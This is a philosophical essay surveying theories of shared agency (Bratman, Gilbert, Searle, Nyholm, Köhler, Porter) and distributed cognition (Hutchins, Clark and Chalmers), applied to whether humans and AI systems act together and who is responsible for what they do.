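Bratman confines his account to "modest sociality", meaning small groups in which nobody has authority over anybody else. Most workplaces are not like this. Shapiro thinks that theories like Bratman's leave out two features of almost every large organisation: some participants can tell others what to do, and many participants, such as conscripts in an army, do not care whether the joint project succeeds. He opens his paper with a passage from Marx that describes the connection between wage-labourers' tasks as a plan that the capitalist draws up and imposes on them. Shapiro aims to extend Bratman's insights into a theory that covers institutions with authority and alienated members as well as small groups such as duets.

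The licensing office case needs an extension of this kind because the manager has already divided the questions between the official and the AI system, leaving the two with nothing to bargain about. If people can act together under orders, neither the AI system's inability to negotiate its role nor the official's boredom with licences shows that the two aren't acting together. But the manager took part too, and the more of the plan the manager supplies, the stranger it is to single out the official and the AI system as *the* pair that acted.

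### Searle's we-intentions

John Searle thinks that people who act together have we-intentions, which are primitive in the sense that they can't be analysed into intentions of the form "I will do this" plus beliefs about other people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* recounts his best-known example, in which people scattered around a park run to a shelter because it has started to rain. A dance troupe performing in the park could make the same movements, but only the dancers would be doing something together. Searle locates the difference in each dancer's mind. Each dancer has a we-intention, which they could express as "we are running to the shelter", and their own intention to run derives from it.

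Searle argues for this with the example of a graduating class at a business school. The graduates have all learned Adam Smith's theory of the invisible hand, which says that people benefit everyone by pursuing their own interests. Each intends to do his part in helping humanity by being selfish, and believes that the others will do the same. They have a common goal, but they are not cooperating. Searle concludes that an analysis in terms of individual intentions cannot guarantee cooperation. Including cooperation in what each person intends would make the analysis circular.

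Searle published this argument in 1990 against an earlier analysis by Raimo Tuomela and Kaarlo Miller. It works less well against Bratman, because the graduates don't try to mesh their plans or respond to one another, and so they fail Bratman's conditions too. Searle can still say that Bratman's conditions describe very good coordination but leave out the "we". The disagreement is then about whether anything remains to be explained, and examples won't do much to settle it.

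Searle's account also has the odd consequence that a person can have a we-intention that nobody else shares, because a we-intention exists in one person's head. A man who thinks he is helping someone push a stalled car has one even if the other person is only stretching his calves, or if the man is hallucinating and nobody is there. The engineer who wrote the safety manual with an AI system could therefore have a genuine we-intention about the manual even if the system had no intentions, so her sense that "we" wrote it would be no evidence about the system.

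### Gilbert's joint commitment

Gilbert thinks that Bratman leaves out what people who act together owe each other. Suppose Jack and Sue are walking together and Jack gets so far ahead that Sue can't keep up. She is entitled to rebuke him, but a stranger on the same pavement would not be. The intentions in Bratman's account seem unable to explain this, because Jack's own intention commits him only to himself, and he can drop it at will.

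Gilbert (2009) argues in *Shared intention and personal intentions* that people share an intention when they are jointly committed to intend something "as a body". They create a joint commitment by openly expressing to one another that they are ready to enter it. If Gina suggests going to the library this afternoon and Harry says "Sure", that is enough. Gilbert argues that any theory of shared intention must meet three criteria. Under the obligation criterion, each party owes it to the others to do his or her part. Under the concurrence criterion, no party can change or cancel the shared intention without the others' agreement. Under the disjunction criterion, the parties can share an intention even if none of them personally intends to contribute. For example, if Gina and Harry each privately decide over lunch not to go, they still share the intention to go until they talk to each other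 about it.

Bratman agrees that people who act together often have obligations to one another, but he thinks these come from promises, from reliance that one person has deliberately encouraged, or from ordinary moral rules. He imagines a string quartet whose members have been reading Ayn Rand and insist that they owe each other nothing. They can still play together, coordinating through their interlocking intentions and their skill. He also finds it hard to believe that people who commit torture together owe it to each other to carry on.

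Gilbert replies that the obligations are of a special, non-moral kind and bind even someone the others coerced into joining. This reply is consistent, but it weakens the original appeal of her view. Sue's complaint against Jack sounded like an everyday complaint about inconsiderate behaviour. If the same sort of obligation holds between torturers, it is less clear that Sue was relying on it.

### Less demanding accounts

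Bratman's travellers have intentions about each other's intentions. Pacherie (2013), in *Intentional joint agency*, points out that young children seem to cooperate long before they have mastered such thoughts. In *Framing Joint Action*, Pacherie argues more generally that Bratman demands too much cognitive sophistication and that Gilbert builds in more obligation than shared intention needs.

Pacherie's alternative, "shared intention lite", relies on an idea from economics called team reasoning. Suppose two players must each choose High or Low without communicating. Both get £10 if they both choose High, £1 if they both choose Low, and nothing if they differ. If each player asks what is best for himself, the game has no clear answer, because his best choice is whatever the other player chooses. If they each ask "What should we do?", the answer is that both should choose High. The lecture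 slides *From Team Reasoning to Shared Intention* quote Pacherie's conditions. Two people share an intention to do something if each thinks of himself as a member of their team and believes that the other does too, each reasons that this is the best choice for the team, and each therefore intends to do his part. Neither has to think about how their subplans interlock. Pacherie grants that this account has limits and that people sometimes need other ways to form a shared intention.

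While Pacherie reduces what partners must understand about each other's minds, Asarnow, in *Shared Agency without Shared Intention*, removes the need to plan. He imagines a series of creatures with beliefs and desires but no lasting plans. The simplest has no desires about what others do and, like a player in a game-theory textbook, cares only about the payoff. The second also wants others to behave in certain ways, so it may coax them or remove obstacles for them. The third can also have beliefs and desires about other creatures' beliefs and desires. It can want a companion to walk with it *because the companion wants to*, and want neither of them to thwart the other.

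Asarnow compares two creatures of the third kind with two people who meet by chance on Fifth Avenue, chat for six blocks and part. He argues that if the people's stroll is shared agency, so is the creatures', provided that the creatures keep acting on these desires. But the creatures could not organise a party together, let alone run a company. His argument would therefore be more useful for the case of a robot that passes tools to a mechanic than for the engineer's manual, which took months of planning.

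Strasser and Wilby apply the same strategy to machines in *The AI-Stance*. They think some interactions between humans and machines fall between using a tool and working with a full partner, and they call these minimal, asymmetric joint actions. They reject two arguments that would exclude machines from the outset. The first, from Donald Davidson, is that nobody can have a single intention without a network of beliefs; someone who intends to pour coffee must believe that coffee is a liquid, that liquids pour, and so on. Strasser and Wilby answer that infants and some animals appear to take part in joint actions without such a network. The second, from Searle, is that mental states are biological, like digestion. Strasser and Wilby answer that living bodies may be only one way to realise agency.

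Strasser and Wilby find Bratman's requirement that both partners intend the end harder to deal with. Two people making hollandaise sauce are not really collaborating if one is doing it at gunpoint. In their view, an AI system can be so good at finding means that a human defers to it completely, but it cannot choose, evaluate or reconsider ends, because designers or users supply them. They recommend treating the machine as fully rational about means and not rational at all about ends.

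This makes the machine different from the cook at gunpoint, whose own aims somebody is overriding. It doesn't show that the machine shares the human's end in Bratman's sense. An employee also works towards ends someone else has chosen, but can ask whether they are worth pursuing. Strasser and Wilby acknowledge that they have lowered the standard for one partner, and their proposal is only as good as the case for having such a category. Whether present AI systems meet even the lower standard is a separate question.

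### Nyholm's supervised machines

Nyholm describes a ladder of increasingly sophisticated kinds of agency and asks how far up it an automated car gets. The lowest rung is pursuing a goal in response to one's surroundings, as Pettit's bottle-lifting robot does. An agent on the next rung also follows rules, like a footballer who tries to score without handling the ball. Above that is supervised agency, in which an authority watches the agent and can stop it or take over, as a referee can. At the top is responsible agency, which requires understanding criticism and being able to defend one's conduct or change it. Each kind may be limited to a particular domain, such as traffic. Nyholm's verdicts are these:

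| | Automated car | Small child | Adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pursues goals | yes | yes | yes |
| Follows rules while doing so | yes | yes | yes |
| Acts under supervision | yes | yes | yes, but can also act without it |
| Acts responsibly | no | no | yes |
| Can act individually | no | yes | yes |
| Can collaborate | yes | yes | yes |
| Can be the responsible authority in a collaboration | no | no | yes |

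Nyholm claims that the car can collaborate but cannot act individually, and explains this with two cases about a child. A child who plays with its toys while its parents watch is acting individually, because the child wanted to play. A child who rakes leaves because a parent asked it to, while the parent checks that it is raking properly, is collaborating with the parent, even if the child does most of the work. The parent supervises in both cases, but only the raking serves a goal that the parent set. The car is always like the child raking leaves, because a traveller decides to go to the grocery store, lawmakers and designers decide how the car should treat traffic rules and safety, and somebody can always stop or modify the car.

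To show who is responsible, Nyholm gives the example of an adult and a child who rob a bank on the adult's initiative. The child carries the gun and does most of the work, while the adult supervises and would step in with orders if necessary. Most people would hold the adult responsible, because the adult began the robbery, managed it and, unlike the child, is a fully responsible agent. Nyholm thinks a person who supervises a car on autopilot and would take over if necessary is likewise responsible, even though the car does most of the driving.

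Which human is responsible depends on who supervises the AI. Nyholm contrasts two crashes from 2016. In February, one of Google's test cars hit a bus in California, and Google accepted some of the responsibility and promised to update the software. In May, a Tesla on autopilot hit a truck that its sensors had missed, killing the man in the car, and Tesla stressed that the customer is "always in control and responsible". Nyholm finds Tesla's view reasonable when the person in the car actively supervises the driving. When the makers monitor the car and keep adjusting how it drives, he thinks they are mainly responsible. Many cases fall in between, since an owner can choose the destination while the company determines how the car gets there. Nyholm doesn't try to settle these cases, but he suggests asking who can stop the car, whose preferences its driving style follows, who is best placed to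 observe it, and who understands in broad terms how it works.

Nyholm argues against writers who think that such machines leave nobody responsible. Robert Sparrow, for example, argues that programmers cannot predict what an autonomous weapon will do, that officers' orders do not fully determine it, and that one cannot punish the weapon. Nyholm replies that unpredictability alone excuses no one. He holds that someone who chooses to use dangerous equipment that runs on a randomising algorithm is responsible for the harm it does. He thinks a responsibility gap would arise only if the machine acted independently, as a military robot would if it appeared on a battlefield out of thin air. He accepts that humans might one day lose control of advanced robots but does not extend his analysis to that case.

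Nyholm's argument about responsibility is more convincing than his claim about collaboration. He cites Gilbert on doing things together, but he does not ask whether the car intends that they get to the store or owes the traveller anything. He thinks it is enough that a human sets the goal and supervises. By this test a sheepdog collaborates with a shepherd, which sounds right, but a robot vacuum cleaner also collaborates with the person who switches it on and checks the carpet afterwards. Sebastian Köhler objects that machines like Nyholm's are instruments. Nyholm could accept this and keep most of what he says about responsibility, because people who start, supervise and can stop a machine are answerable for it whether it is their partner or their tool.

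### How two agents divide control

On Bratman's account, the two parties have control because there is no other agent who could have it. As Butterfill quotes him, small-scale shared agency requires "nothing fundamentally new" once there are individual planners who know enough about each other's minds. But David Velleman questions how two people can both have control over the same thing. To intend something is to settle it, so a person can intend only what they take to be up to them. If it is up to one diner whether the two of them have dinner together, it is unclear how it can also be up to the other.

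Bratman answers by appealing to the condition that each keeps the intention only as long as the other does. Each traveller can be confident that, if she continues to intend the trip, the other will too, and that they will then go. So each can correctly believe that she controls whether they go, without depriving the other of control over his own intentions. Some philosophers wonder whether predicting a partner's behaviour in this way is compatible with treating him as a partner. If Bratman is right, though, both parties can control the same outcome, each partly through the other's willingness to continue, and more control for one party need not mean less for the other. Their control can also be very unequal, as with Nyholm's car, which controls the steering while humans control the destination and can end the trip.

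Gilbert sometimes sounds closer to the group-agent view. She calls people who are jointly committed a plural subject, and in a passage that Butterfill quotes she says that they "have created a third thing", of which each is a part. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Shared Agency*, she denies that there is any entity beyond the individuals, and her talk of plural subjects is arguably best read as a claim about their special rights and obligations. The parties commit themselves to *emulate* a single body as far as they can, which two people can do without becoming one. Blomberg argues in *Intentional cooperation* that Gilbert's account fails to capture what is cooperative about acting together if the parties think of themselves as one agent, but that a suitably qualified version succeeds if they think of themselves as one body.

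Gilbert differs from Bratman mainly over how a joint action can end. On Bratman's account, either party can end it by changing their mind, although doing so may break a promise. On Gilbert's, either can walk off, but only both together can cancel the commitment. A pair with this power is still far from being a group agent in List and Pettit's sense. List and Pettit hold that a single joint action, such as carrying a piano downstairs, is not enough to make a group an agent, because nobody can say much about what the group would do if its beliefs or desires were different.

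Even if the AI system in the licensing office can have the intentions that Bratman requires, the office as first described falls well short of his other conditions. Neither the official nor the AI system adjusts to the other, which is why their conflicting assumptions about solvent went unnoticed. Asarnow uses the term "prepackaging" for cases in which people plan together and then proceed in parallel. Bratman excludes these cases because he requires participants to respond to each other as they act. The office is even further from acting together than these cases are, since the manager did the planning. The official and the AI system are more like the strangers on the pavement than the friends.

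The official and the AI system would be more like the friends if the system told the official how much solvent it expected on the site, the official then went back to the statute, and each kept working on the file because the other did. Each would then have some influence over the other's finding, and so more control over the licence than a veto gives. The same changes would also make the office a better candidate for group agency, so choosing between the two answers would require looking beyond a single file to whether the office keeps its judgements consistent with one another over the years.

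Gilbert's account is less favorable to this view. It treats the parties' obligations to each other and their shared power to cancel the commitment as essential, and the official and the AI system seem to lack both. If the official abandons a file halfway through, the applicant and the manager can complain, but few people would say that the official has wronged the AI system. The manager also does not need the system's agreement to replace it. Two human officials, by contrast, could easily be jointly committed to deciding files together.

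Nyholm would probably count the AI system as a collaborator, since humans set its task and can withdraw it. But his questions about supervision mostly weigh against holding the official responsible, because the official cannot assess the engineering data or correct a mistaken finding about safety. The manager can stop using the system, and the company that built it can change how it judges safety. If the system passes a dangerous plant, the manager and the company would be the first to bear responsibility by Nyholm's reasoning.

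## The view that the pair is one thinking system but not one agent

A system can work something out without having aims of its own. According to the thinking-system answer, the official and the AI system worked out the licensing decision as a single system, but the aims it served belonged to people. The idea comes from research on distributed cognition, and its best-known example is an airline cockpit.

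### How a cockpit remembers

*How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds* (Hutchins, 1995) describes how the crew of an MD-80, a mid-sized jet, prepares to land. Hutchins was a trained pilot and had observed crews on more than 100 flights.

An airliner's wings suit fast flight. To fly slowly enough to land, the crew has to enlarge them in stages by extending panels called slats and flaps. Each stage has a minimum safe speed, which depends on the aircraft's weight. If the aircraft drops below that speed before the crew extends the next panels, it comes close to stalling, which is very dangerous near the ground. If the crew extends them much too early, the faster air strains them. The crew therefore needs several exact numbers during a busy part of the flight, and gets them like this:

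1. The airline's manual has a table of speeds for different weights, and the MD-80 carries a booklet with a card for each weight, usually in steps of 2,000 pounds. Almost half an hour before landing, the pilot who is not flying reads the aircraft's weight from a display, say 121,600 pounds. That pilot opens the booklet at the card for 122,000 pounds and puts it where both pilots can see it.
2. The same pilot reads the speeds aloud, and the pilot who is flying repeats them. Each slides small markers, known as speed bugs, around the edge of their own airspeed dial. For this weight, the markers go at 227, 177, 152 and 128 knots.
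3. Ten or fifteen minutes later, the aircraft slows and the needle on the dial moves towards the marker at 227. The pilot who is flying calls out the name of the next wing setting, and the other pilot moves a handle to the matching label.
4. On the final approach, both pilots check their markers against the card and against each other's dial. The pilot who is not flying then calls out the speed whenever it strays more than five knots from the target.

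Nobody in the cockpit calculates the speeds, because each card shows a weight and the speeds that go with it. A pilot who picks the card with the right weight automatically gets the right speeds. Once the markers are in place, the pilots don't have to remember the speeds or even read the numbers on the dial. They only have to see how close the needle is to a marker and know which wing setting the marker stands for.

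An orange marker on the airspeed indicator shows the target speed for the final approach. Its base is about ten knots wide, so if the needle points at any part of the base, the pilots know without subtracting that the aircraft is within five knots of the target. Pilots found this use for the base, which the designers hadn't planned. An engineer who wrote the specifications for a Boeing airspeed indicator told Hutchins that the specifications didn't give the base's width.

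Hutchins thinks it is a mistake to describe speed bugs as memory aids, as people often do, because they reduce how much pilots need to remember without improving any pilot's memory. In his view, the cockpit as a whole remembers the speeds, because it contains a stored record that organises what happens later. A complete theory of human memory would not explain how the crew extends the flaps at the right speed, since so much of the remembering happens outside anyone's head.

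One could accept these facts and still say that two pilots remembered the speeds with the help of cards and markers. Hutchins gives a stylised description of a standard procedure, not an experiment, and it doesn't rule this out. The case for his description is that it draws attention to things a study of the pilots' memories would miss, such as how long each record lasts and who can see it.

### Thinking without aims

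Hutchins describes how the cockpit represents and processes information. He doesn't ask whether the cockpit is an agent, and his account doesn't require it to want anything, which List considers necessary for agency.

One part of the cockpit, the autothrottle, does behave as if it had a goal. It adjusts engine power to hold the speed that the crew has set, which the orange marker shows. By the standard that Pettit applies to his bottle-lifting robot, the autothrottle may well be a minimal agent. But its goal is only to hold that speed, not to land the plane.

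If the airport closes its runway, the pilots can decide to fly somewhere else, and the cards and markers will serve the new plan just as well. Any aim that an observer might attribute to the cockpit as a whole is already an aim of the pilots or the airline. The charge of redundancy therefore applies to the claim that the cockpit has aims of its own, but not to the claim that it has a memory, because the pilots do not remember everything that the cockpit remembers.

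A defender of the group-agent answer could point out that the cockpit also corrects itself. The card sits a few inches below the display of the aircraft's actual weight, so either pilot can notice that someone chose the wrong card. The licensing office had no such check on its conflicting assumptions about solvent, but a form that required each finding to include the assumed tonnage would provide one. The official would see the two numbers side by side and send the file back. It would be odd if a new line on a form turned the office into an agent. Pettit's group agents keep their judgements consistent in pursuit of their own aims, and the form would make the office's judgements consistent without giving it any aims.

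Research on distributed cognition does not by itself show, however, that the pair is one thinking system but not one agent. *Vocabulary at the Living–Machine Interface*, a review of the terms that different fields use, reports that researchers in this tradition see agency as emerging across whole networks of people and technology. This view combines Hutchins's account of cognition with the claim that the system as a whole has no aims of its own, and that claim needs defending case by case.

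### Otto's notebook

Andy Clark and David Chalmers proposed the extended mind in 1998. Their example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and relies on a notebook for things other people would remember, such as the address of a museum he wants to visit. As *Enacting Media* explains, they think the notebook serves as Otto's memory, so his beliefs depend on his brain and the notebook together.

They don't think that every device becomes part of its user's mind. *Reclaim your extended mind*, a blog post, quotes four features of Otto's notebook that matter to them:

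- Otto uses it constantly and rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant.
- He can get at the information without difficulty.
- He automatically accepts what he finds there.
- He consciously accepted the information at some point in the past, and it is in the notebook because he did.

Writers often cite Clark and Chalmers alongside Hutchins, but their theories differ on who is in control. If Clark and Chalmers are right, Otto's notebook is part of his mind and has no aims of its own, so he has not handed anything over to it. Whatever it contributes to the trip is his own contribution, and he remains in control. The cockpit system Hutchins describes is not part of any one person's mind, so finding out who controls the landing means asking whose aims the system serves and which of those people can affect what it does.

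On Clark and Chalmers's view, if someone secretly changes the address in Otto's notebook, this changes what Otto believes. If someone secretly moves a speed bug, the cockpit's record changes, but both pilots may still believe that the right speed is 227 knots.

Clark has sometimes sounded more like Hutchins, as in a passage quoted in *Enacting Media* about external structures that spread human reason across social and physical networks with their own dynamics. Even so, the licensing office fits Hutchins's theory much better than the extended mind. In one version, the official privately thought that the plant was unsafe while the AI system found it safe. If the system were part of the official's mind, the official would believe both. Clark and Chalmers can avoid this result because the official does not automatically accept what the system returns, but then their theory does not apply to the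 office. Hutchins's approach allows the parts of a system to disagree.

### Conversational AI

In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), Clark argues that it is human nature to build hybrid thinking systems that incorporate non-biological resources, and that this should change how people think about the threats and promise of AI. But unlike a notebook, a chatbot replies, its replies change, and it belongs to a company.

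Someone who uses a chatbot all day may well meet the conditions about constant use and easy access. But chatbots are useful largely because they return things that their users have never thought, and so can't have accepted in the past. Requiring past acceptance may be too strict, since people hold plenty of beliefs that they never consciously considered. Without that requirement, however, automatic acceptance becomes much riskier. Otto can safely trust his notebook because he wrote it, whereas a chatbot user would be trusting text that a company's system has just produced.

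*Ep. 14*, a podcast episode about Clark's paper, discusses his term "extended cognitive hygiene". If such hygiene includes checking an AI system's output before accepting it, then the more carefully users check, the less they meet the conditions that Otto met, since he trusted his notebook automatically. The overworked official who signs whatever the AI system returns is much more like Otto. On the extended-mind view this official's mind has grown, but few people would conclude that the official has gained control.

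*The coalescent architecture of agency* nearly reverses Otto's conditions. It predicts whether people keep their agency when they work with AI from four things: whether they understand the domain, whether they can critically evaluate the AI system's output, whether they have the authority to override it, and who bears responsibility. None of these depends on how smoothly the human and the AI system work together. The licensing official does badly on these criteria where safety is concerned, because the official can't evaluate the engineering data or overturn the AI system's finding.

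Other writers think that generative AI needs its own category. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, coin the word "midtended" for processes that fall between creation a person directs from within and thinking that extends into things outside the body. The engineer's safety manual may be an example. The AI system proposed a sentence she had not had in mind, and it is in the manual because she kept it. *Transforming Agency* (2024) treats language models as automata that transform human agency without being agents themselves. If that is right, the engineer and the system could have done their thinking together even though only she was an agent.

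Chatbots fit Hutchins's framework more easily than Clark and Chalmers's, because a cockpit, unlike Otto's notebook, doesn't depend on anyone accepting information automatically. *Cognitive Integration for Hybrid Collective Agency* contrasts Otto's trust, which rests on the notebook's physical reliability and past success, with a cockpit's reliability, which comes from roles and standard procedures. Pilots repeat numbers back and check each other's dials, and a team could check a chatbot's replies in the same way.

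But the cockpit's records also last for predictable lengths of time. The cards stay valid for the aircraft's working life, the markers for one approach, and a spoken number only while someone is listening. A chatbot may answer the same question differently tomorrow, and the company that runs it may replace the underlying model. If a manufacturer could change the speed cards every night without notice, a crew checking its markers against the card would confirm only that they matched the latest version.

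The company also has aims. If it designs a chatbot to keep people subscribing, the system of user and chatbot partly serves the company's purposes. The thinking-system answer places control with the people whose aims the system serves, and the user may not be the only one. The answer is harder to state if the AI system is itself an agent, because one member of the pair then has aims that may not be any person's. A defender would have to say that those aims belong to the AI system and not to the pair.

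### Cognitive bloat

If a device becomes part of a mind whenever it contributes enough to someone's thinking, minds become absurdly large. *Cognitive Integration for Hybrid Collective Agency* illustrates this problem, known as cognitive bloat, with a scholar who uses Google and Wikipedia to write a philosophy paper. Their servers contribute a great deal to her reasoning, so her mind would temporarily include machines she has never seen and doesn't control.

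The same paper reports that Robert Rupert raised a similar worry in 2004 with the example of a phone book. He also argued that notebooks and human memory work too differently to count as one scientific kind. Old memories interfere with new ones, but the addresses in a notebook don't interfere with one another. People also remember information better if they produced it themselves. *Cognitive Integration for Hybrid Collective Agency* replies that this objection loses its force against AI systems, because they are active and human feedback keeps reshaping them. But an active system need not work like human memory, and its activity may even add to the differences.

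These objections count more against the extended mind than against distributed cognition. Hutchins doesn't claim that a cockpit remembers as people do, and he stresses that a marker is much less likely than a pilot to "forget" its value. He also doesn't claim that tools become part of anyone's mind. Google's servers can be part of the system that produced the scholar's paper without any of her beliefs being in a data centre. A researcher can draw the system's boundary around whatever takes part in the task, and redraw it for another task. An agent's boundary should not depend on what an observer wants to explain, which is one more reason not to treat every thinking system as an agent.

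The usual reply to cognitive bloat is that some contributions are constitutive, meaning that they make the contributor part of the system, while others are merely instrumental. The distinction is reasonable, but *Cognitive Integration for Hybrid Collective Agency* explains it in two ways that don't agree. The main text requires a component to be inseparable and indispensable, as already mentioned. A note in the paper instead requires a constitutive contribution to help construct meaning within shared norms, whereas a calculator only gives auxiliary support.

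A test of indispensability would exclude much of the cockpit, the best-known example of distributed cognition, because the cockpit's memory is reliable thanks to its many backups. No speed card is indispensable, since the manual contains the same figures. The pilots also have two dials, and each can correct the other. The same test might include the scholar's search engine, if she had no other way to find her sources. The pilots' spoken calls meet the requirement about meaning and norms, but a speed bug probably doesn't. Applying that requirement to an AI system would require knowing whether the system can take part in shared norms, which is disputed.

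The paper also requires "strong equivalence", meaning that continuous, stable feedback in both directions integrates the human's and the AI system's processing. This requirement is closer to something one could observe. But the paper then says a diagnostic AI system lacks strong equivalence because it cannot understand a patient's emotions as a doctor can, which has little to do with feedback. By that reasoning, the paper's main example of a hybrid agent, a physician and an AI system, would not qualify.

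Biempica (2026), in *Operationalizing Extended Cognition in Human–AI Systems*, acknowledges that researchers have struggled to separate parts of cognition from background conditions that merely affect it, and raises the idea of mutual manipulability. Roughly, something is part of a process if changing it changes the process and changing the process changes it. A speed bug meets this test because moving it changes when the crew extends the flaps, and a heavier aircraft leads the crew to move it. The cockpit's oxygen supply does not meet the test. The pilots would remember nothing without oxygen, but changing how they remember speeds does not affect the supply.

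This test has the advantage of being feasible, and it deals well with background conditions, but it doesn't obviously exclude the servers. Shutting them down would disrupt the scholar's work, and changing her questions changes what they do. So we don't yet have a test that would tell a team whether its AI system's contribution is constitutive, making it part of the team's thinking, or instrumental, making it a tool. That may matter less than it seems for the question of control, because Google, not the scholar, can change the servers, wherever anyone draws the boundary.

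### Knowing who knows what

Speed cards work without containing any information about the pilots, but people who divide up what they know have to know whom to ask. Psychologists call a group's knowledge of who knows what "transactive memory". In a couple, one partner may remember the relatives' birthdays while the other keeps track of the bills. Neither could list everything the couple knows, but each knows when to ask the other, so both can use all of it.

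Transactive memory connects thinking systems with groups because it depends on what members believe about each other. A group agent would need something like it to correct itself. If two of an office's findings conflict, somebody has to know who made them before anyone can reconsider them.

Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney (2026), in *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups*, describe human-AI groups as networks and consider attention, memory and reasoning between members as well as within each one. They warn of blind spots in diagnosis when a clinical team misjudges which human or machine is responsible for which judgement. The same could happen in the licensing office. The official might assume that the AI system compares the amount of solvent with the legal limit, while the company that built it assumed that a lawyer would, so nobody would check.

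Keeping track of who knows what is harder when one member is an AI system. An official who has learned over a year that the system is good with pressure vessels and poor with old drawings may have to start again after an update. The system may also have no record of what the official knows. And a chatbot may give a fluent answer on a subject it handles badly, when a human colleague would often say that someone else knows better.

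Hemmatian and colleagues describe a trade-off between efficiency and redundancy. A network can pass information on quickly and with little effort, or it can carry duplicate messages that protect it from errors. Relying on other people's memories saves everyone effort, but it leaves the group vulnerable if only one member knows something and gets it wrong. Airlines accept some duplication by using two dials and having pilots repeat numbers aloud. The licensing office as first described has no duplication, because nobody checks either finding.

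Even a group with an excellent transactive memory need not be an agent. Hemmatian and colleagues define a network's collective cognition as its capacity to pursue, as a unit, "the goal for which it was assembled", which allows the goal to come from whoever assembled it. A couple may well have goals of its own, but they don't come from each partner knowing what the other remembers.

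## The view that the human acts and the AI is an instrument

If all the aims of a thinking system belong to people, it may be simpler to say that the people act and the rest of the system is equipment. One objection is that an automated car, unlike ordinary equipment, makes decisions, such as when to brake. Köhler (2020), in *Instrumental Robots*, accepts that such a car is an agent but argues that people still use it as an instrument.

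He adopts List and Pettit's definition of an agent and thinks that even AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, probably meets it, because it represents the position on the board, aims to win and picks its moves accordingly. He also accepts Nyholm's claim that automated cars act under supervision. He denies only that supervising an agent amounts to collaborating with it.

### Why the passenger and the car are not acting together

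Köhler discusses Nyholm's case of a supervised car on autopilot. The passenger intends to use the car to get home, and the car, once instructed, pursues a destination. Neither needs to intend that *they* drive home, and the car does its job without such an intention. So the case need not meet Bratman's first condition, that each party intends the joint activity. If it doesn't, it also fails his conditions on meshing subplans and openness, because they concern the intentions that the first condition requires.

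The case for a shared intention is weaker for the car than for the passenger. Bratman's sense of "travel together" requires very little, so the passenger could perhaps be said to intend that the two of them reach the house. But a car that would drive to the same address with nobody in it has no intention about the passenger.

Since a passenger gives a car orders, Köhler also considers Shapiro's extension of Bratman's account to groups in which one party has authority. In such groups, the subordinate adjusts its plans to fit its orders. This changes how the plans come to mesh, but both parties must still intend the joint activity. Shapiro's own theory requires only that they accept a shared plan, but the car need not accept one either. Other theories of shared intention support Nyholm's view even less. Köhler argues that only agents capable of moral responsibility could have the obligations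 Gilbert describes, and that Searle's we-intentions are biological.

The argument shows only that supervision is not enough for collaboration. Köhler allows that somebody might build an AI system that met Bratman's conditions, but he expects that most systems won't need to, since their users only want a service. That is convincing for a drive home but less so for the engineer's safety manual, because an AI system that didn't keep track of what she and it were trying to produce would have been much less useful to her.

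### Responsibility for a dog

Köhler thinks people already know how to assign responsibility when someone uses a minimal agent, because they have long used animals, such as police attack dogs. Whoever trains and sells such a dog must prepare it properly for the work, make sure its handler can control it, warn the buyer about the risks and check that handlers are competent. The handler must protect bystanders, know what the dog might do, and not treat it in ways that make it more dangerous. If the dog mauls someone, the question is which of these people failed to do their part.

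Similar norms apply to the people who design and use AI systems. Köhler thinks these norms should be stricter than those for dogs, because people have more control over how an AI system behaves. He thinks the instrument's agency makes no difference in itself. If a dog and a randomising machine each have a five per cent chance of harming a bystander, he sees no moral difference between using the dog and using the machine. He adds that Nyholm's questions about who can stop a car and who understands how it works are the ones we would ask about any instrument.

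Like Nyholm, Köhler doesn't think unpredictability alone excuses anyone. A strong chess engine's moves are unpredictable but harmless. Whoever sends an armed robot into combat without being able to predict what it will do is reckless, and so is responsible for the result. A well-tested car carries a small risk that its makers can't rule out. If that risk was low enough and everyone took due care, Köhler calls the resulting harm an accident for which nobody is responsible, as with any other instrument.

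Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio warn against comparing robots with animals. According to the University of Bergen's summary of their paper, they accept that people can train both and that both can help or harm, but they stress that animals suffer and robots do not. They recommend caution about the comparison in debates about legal liability as well as moral status. The philosophy blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2019) finds some of their criticisms valid and others less so. The point about suffering bears mainly on what a handler owes a dog, and it is less clear why it should affect what the handler owes a bystander.

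### Delegation

In *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, Porter (2021) accepts that these systems are tools but thinks the description is incomplete. Following the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci, she distinguishes between cooking with utensils and having someone cook for you. An autonomous system replaces a person in a task that would require them to make decisions. A washing machine also runs unattended, but its makers and user have settled in advance what it will do. The instructions for a learning system leave much of its behaviour open. Porter therefore calls the system a proxy and the people who delegate decisions to it principals.

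The difference matters most when a system causes harm that nobody foresaw. In one of Porter's examples, a care home uses a robot that helps residents stand up and adapts to their preferences. A resident, Tom, expresses his preferences in an unusual way while a lawnmower is running outside, and the robot wrenches his shoulders and wrists. Nobody controlled the robot at that moment, and perhaps nobody had been careless, so Köhler might have to call this an accident.

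Porter starts from the case of a drunk driver who hits a child. The driver may have had little control by then, but is still answerable because they chose to drink and drive. She argues that responsibility for the robot likewise goes back to the decision to delegate. The principals started the task and authorised a proxy to take a person's place in it, so in her view the consequences are attributable to them as if they had acted personally. There are principals at three levels: those who built the system and set its limits, those who approved it, and those who put it to work, such as the manager of the care home.

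Principals can be answerable for a harm without being to blame for it. For Porter, they escape blame only if they weren't negligent, considered moral questions such as whether the people at risk also benefit, and had a purpose that justified the risk. Helping frail residents to stand might justify it, but saving a little money probably would not. Köhler also makes blame depend on risk and care, so the two accounts will often agree. But Porter requires the principals to explain themselves even when they took every reasonable precaution. This is an advantage because, as she notes, all systems of one type may cause harm in the same way, whereas one dog's bite is little evidence about other dogs.

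However, Porter's account weakens the link between responsibility and control. A manager lifting Tom by hand could have felt him resist and stopped. Porter accepts that principals give up this sort of control when they delegate. Her argument therefore gives more support to the claim that humans must answer for what an AI system does than to the claim that they control it.

*Behind the Paper*, an author's account of an article on human-AI "co-agency", says that "tool" and "autonomous actor" are both incomplete descriptions of AI that works under delegation, supervision and institutional responsibility. Köhler could reply that a police dog also works under all three, and people describe its work without positing a new kind of agency.

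### Individuals and the missing "other"

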